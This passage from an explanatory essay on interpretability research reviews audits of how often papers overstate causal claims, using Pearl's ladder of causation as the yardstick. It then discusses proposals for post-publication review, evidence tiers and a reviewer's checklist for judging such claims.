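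That search does not always succeed. Quirke looked for small sets of heads in 18 combinations, pairing each of the three models with each of the five kinds of problem and a set of factual questions. In 13 of them, ablating the top five heads selectively damaged performance on the target problems. In two, it also damaged performance on other problems, and in three the search failed.

### How often papers claim more than they tested

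Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how well the wording of interpretability papers matches their evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, start from a distinction by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs. Applied to a model that sometimes refuses requests, the rungs are:

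| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations in this layer go together with refusals? | "Refusal is decodable from this layer" |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | "Changing this layer alters refusal on the prompts we tested" |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, would a different activation have led to a refusal? | "On this prompt, the change would have caused a refusal" |

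Pearl's ladder of causation has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on the next. Counterfactual claims are easier to test in networks than in people, however. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a single activation changed. The researcher still has to say what else stays fixed, and one successful rerun can't show that the mechanism is the only one.

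In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extract 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human oversight. The model rated each claim twice, once for the highest rung the method could reach and once for the rung the wording implied. Verbs like "encodes" and "computes", and phrases like "the circuit", counted as implying the top rung.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their evidence supported. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims, typically when a paper used patching and then claimed to have found "the circuit". It was two rungs for 12.4%, as when a paper treated probe results as evidence that the model "encodes" something. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text. The average rate of overstated claims was 64% for papers about circuits and 35% for applied work. When the team excused 12 claims that were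 overstated only because they used conventional phrases, the overall rate fell to 47%. The team gives 47–54% as its robust conclusion.

That range looks too narrow. Seven language models rated the same claims with the same instructions, and they marked between 34% and 66% of them as overstated. Claude Opus 4.5 itself marked only 42% when it used the fixed instructions. All seven models put the wording on the same rung for only 34% of claims. Their overall agreement was 0.56 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa, below the 0.6 threshold that the team had set in advance. Humans checked the ratings of only about 25 claims, and the 50 papers were not a random sample.

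The coding rules also raise the figure, because the team counted "may encode" the same as "encodes" to measure what a hurried reader might take away. They stress that the result doesn't make the findings themselves unreliable. One of their examples of overstated wording comes from a paper that several groups have replicated.

Joshi and colleagues also use their own vocabulary inconsistently. Their coding rules put "encodes" on the top rung, but their checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so an author who followed the checklist could fail the audit. The meaning of "necessary" varies too. Quirke uses it for any component whose removal reliably does damage, while the pilot study treats it as a claim that ablation can't establish. Authors can avoid both disputes by reporting the intervention and its result, for example "zeroing this head lowered accuracy from 94%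 to 71%".

Lin and Liu audited a different omission, the failure to state identification assumptions. These are the conditions that must hold for the data to support a causal claim, and economics papers that make such claims are expected to state them. In activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and a large effect can't confirm this.

Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten well-known interpretability papers, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five supported a causal claim with a score such as faithfulness without separately stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. The two that kept the score separate from the assumptions were both critiques of existing methods. Even if the ten papers had been a random sample, finding none with a section on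 assumptions would be compatible with up to 26% of all such papers having one. Lin and Liu say that the audit can't estimate how common the problem is.

In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They found no paper with a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled. But the coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the count of zero was almost certain before they began. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear. That may be true, but the poor agreement also makes their counts hard to trust. They also say that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, but the study used a different model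 with a single layer.

So neither study can show how often the field overclaims. They are more useful as collections of mistakes to look for. The most common mistake seems to be claiming to have found "the circuit" when the evidence only supports "a circuit".

### Writing the claim

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state what they measured, which rung the method and the claim belong to, what alternatives remain, what they varied and where the result applies. Most of this fits in a few sentences. As an invented example, imagine a study of how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. A first draft of its main claim might be:

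> GPT-2 uses a plural head to make verbs agree with their subjects.

A version that stays with the evidence could be:

> In GPT-2 small, zeroing one head in layer 5 lowered verb agreement accuracy from 94% to 71% on 200 English sentences that we drew at random from a published set. Zeroing any other head in that layer lowered it by at most 3 points. We examined 30 heads before choosing this one. Other heads may contribute, and we did not test other languages or models.

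The second version is longer and less exciting, but another team could prove it wrong. It also includes the number of heads the authors searched.

For a causal claim, Lin and Liu would add a numbered list of assumptions and, for each one, either test it or say what finding would count against it. For the circuit that completes "Mary and John" sentences, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Stating the first assumption would have drawn attention to the circuit's weakest point, its completeness.

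### Who should check, and how

Better wording helps only if someone checks it against the evidence. Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication, on a shared platform where anyone can attach replications, failed experiments and objections to a particular claim. Much of the useful criticism in interpretability now appears in forum posts, chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers can't find it. Advice that proves useful on the platform would gradually become guidelines, much as biologists developed a minimum standard for reporting experiments on gene activity. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others, and warn the followers of a claim if a later study undermined an assumption it relied on.

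This would suit a field where important corrections often arrive a year or more after the original paper. But the platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues describe it as an experiment. Researchers also get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews will change this, and they cite existing discussions on the forum LessWrong as evidence that people will take part.

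*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* says that a good claim should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but leaves open who should check it. If a claim about the cause of a fault is falsifiable, engineers can try a repair and see whether it works. A reproducible claim can reveal that a model reached a good answer through a flawed process, as in the translation example. "Reproducible" here means that the interpretation holds for new runs and new kinds of input, which is much more than getting the same number from the same code. Testers can use a predictive claim to identify inputs that are likely to cause failures before users find them.

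Checking that a rerun gives the same number is still worthwhile. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) argues that reviewers who read only the written account of a study miss errors in its execution. Its system, MechEvalAgent, requires code and other materials along with the text, and explicitly checks whether the code runs and the results replicate. On 30 interpretability studies by people and AI agents, its evaluations agreed with those of human experts and also found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed, an average of 1.7 per study. The count doesn't show how many of these problems would have changed a conclusion.

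Rerunning code can't show that an experiment was the wrong one. In the dispute over permutation networks, a rerun would probably have confirmed both teams' numbers. The explanations failed because each team's tests would also have passed if the other team's explanation were true, and a third group needed a new idea to show this. Continuous review would have given that group a place to attach its result, and the demand for falsifiable claims might have prompted better tests at the start.

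A reviewer also needs a way to express a judgement. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a page on a website about standards for interpretability claims, proposes five tiers:

| Tier | Minimum evidence, in addition to the tiers below |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | An ablation that does more damage than removing random components of the same size |
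| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, has little effect on other behaviours, and gives consistent results |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new kinds of prompt or another model size |
| Validated within scope | A complete account with a tested boundary and a confirmed new prediction |

The weakest kind of evidence determines a claim's tier, so five excellent interventions can't make up for an unreliable measurement. By this standard, most published circuits are only causally suggestive. Induction heads are the best candidates for the fourth tier, and all the examples in the fifth come from toy models. There are two further verdicts, one for claims that the evidence contradicts and one for claims whose evidence fits rival explanations equally well.

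Lan and colleagues suggest using software to help attach probabilities to claims, subject to human approval. Mechanistic Validity rejects scores such as 0.73 because they imply more precision than anyone has. Tiers are more useful to a reviewer because each one shows which experiment is missing. Assigning a tier still involves judgement that the tier doesn't show, for example about whether two methods really have different assumptions.

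### The danger of false rigour

All these proposals contain some form of checklist, and a checklist can make weak work look sound. Researchers who know that reviewers look for a causal intervention, a random baseline and a robustness test will supply all three, perhaps in their easiest form. The permutation studies would have passed many such lists. Lan and colleagues warn about a false sense of rigour and want guidelines treated as one consideration among many. Lin and Liu concede that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones.

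In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether one thing causes another. Mechanistic Validity notes that he did not intend them as a checklist.

The objection is a good reason not to accept or reject papers by counting ticks on a checklist, but a weaker reason to do without checklists. People forget controls, and a missing random baseline is easier to notice when the list includes one. Nobody has yet shown that any of these proposals makes interpretability papers more reliable. Until someone does, reviewers can ask what result would have counted as a failure on each item, and they can repeat at least one check themselves, such as drawing ten new inputs for a published latent, which takes a few minutes.

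### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should start with the strongest sentence in the abstract, because other people will cite it. The next step is to decide what kind of claim it is and check whether the paper has the evidence listed in the matching row. If it doesn't, the last column gives wording that the authors can still defend.

| The authors claim that | Look for | Without it, they can still write |
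|---|---|---|
| Something exists | A case that others can rerun, the number of units inspected, and the same search on a random network | "We observed this pattern in one unit" |
| A component works in a certain way | A prediction that a rival explanation would get wrong, an intervention with a matched control, and the share of behaviour that the account covers | "Ablating this component changes the output on these prompts" |
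| Something is common | A rule for drawing cases, a count with its margin of error, and the number of cases that filters removed or the method couldn't read | "We found 12 examples" |
| One method is better than another | The same cases for both, a simple baseline, several random seeds, and a reading of the results that scored well | "Method A scored higher in this run" |
| The reading holds on other inputs | A random sample of new inputs, and inputs that separate concepts which usually occur together | "The reading fits the examples we chose" |
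| Other components do the same | Several components drawn at random and, for latents, an SAE of a different size | "This head does so" |
| Other networks do the same | The decisive test repeated in networks with different seeds or sizes | "This released model does so" |
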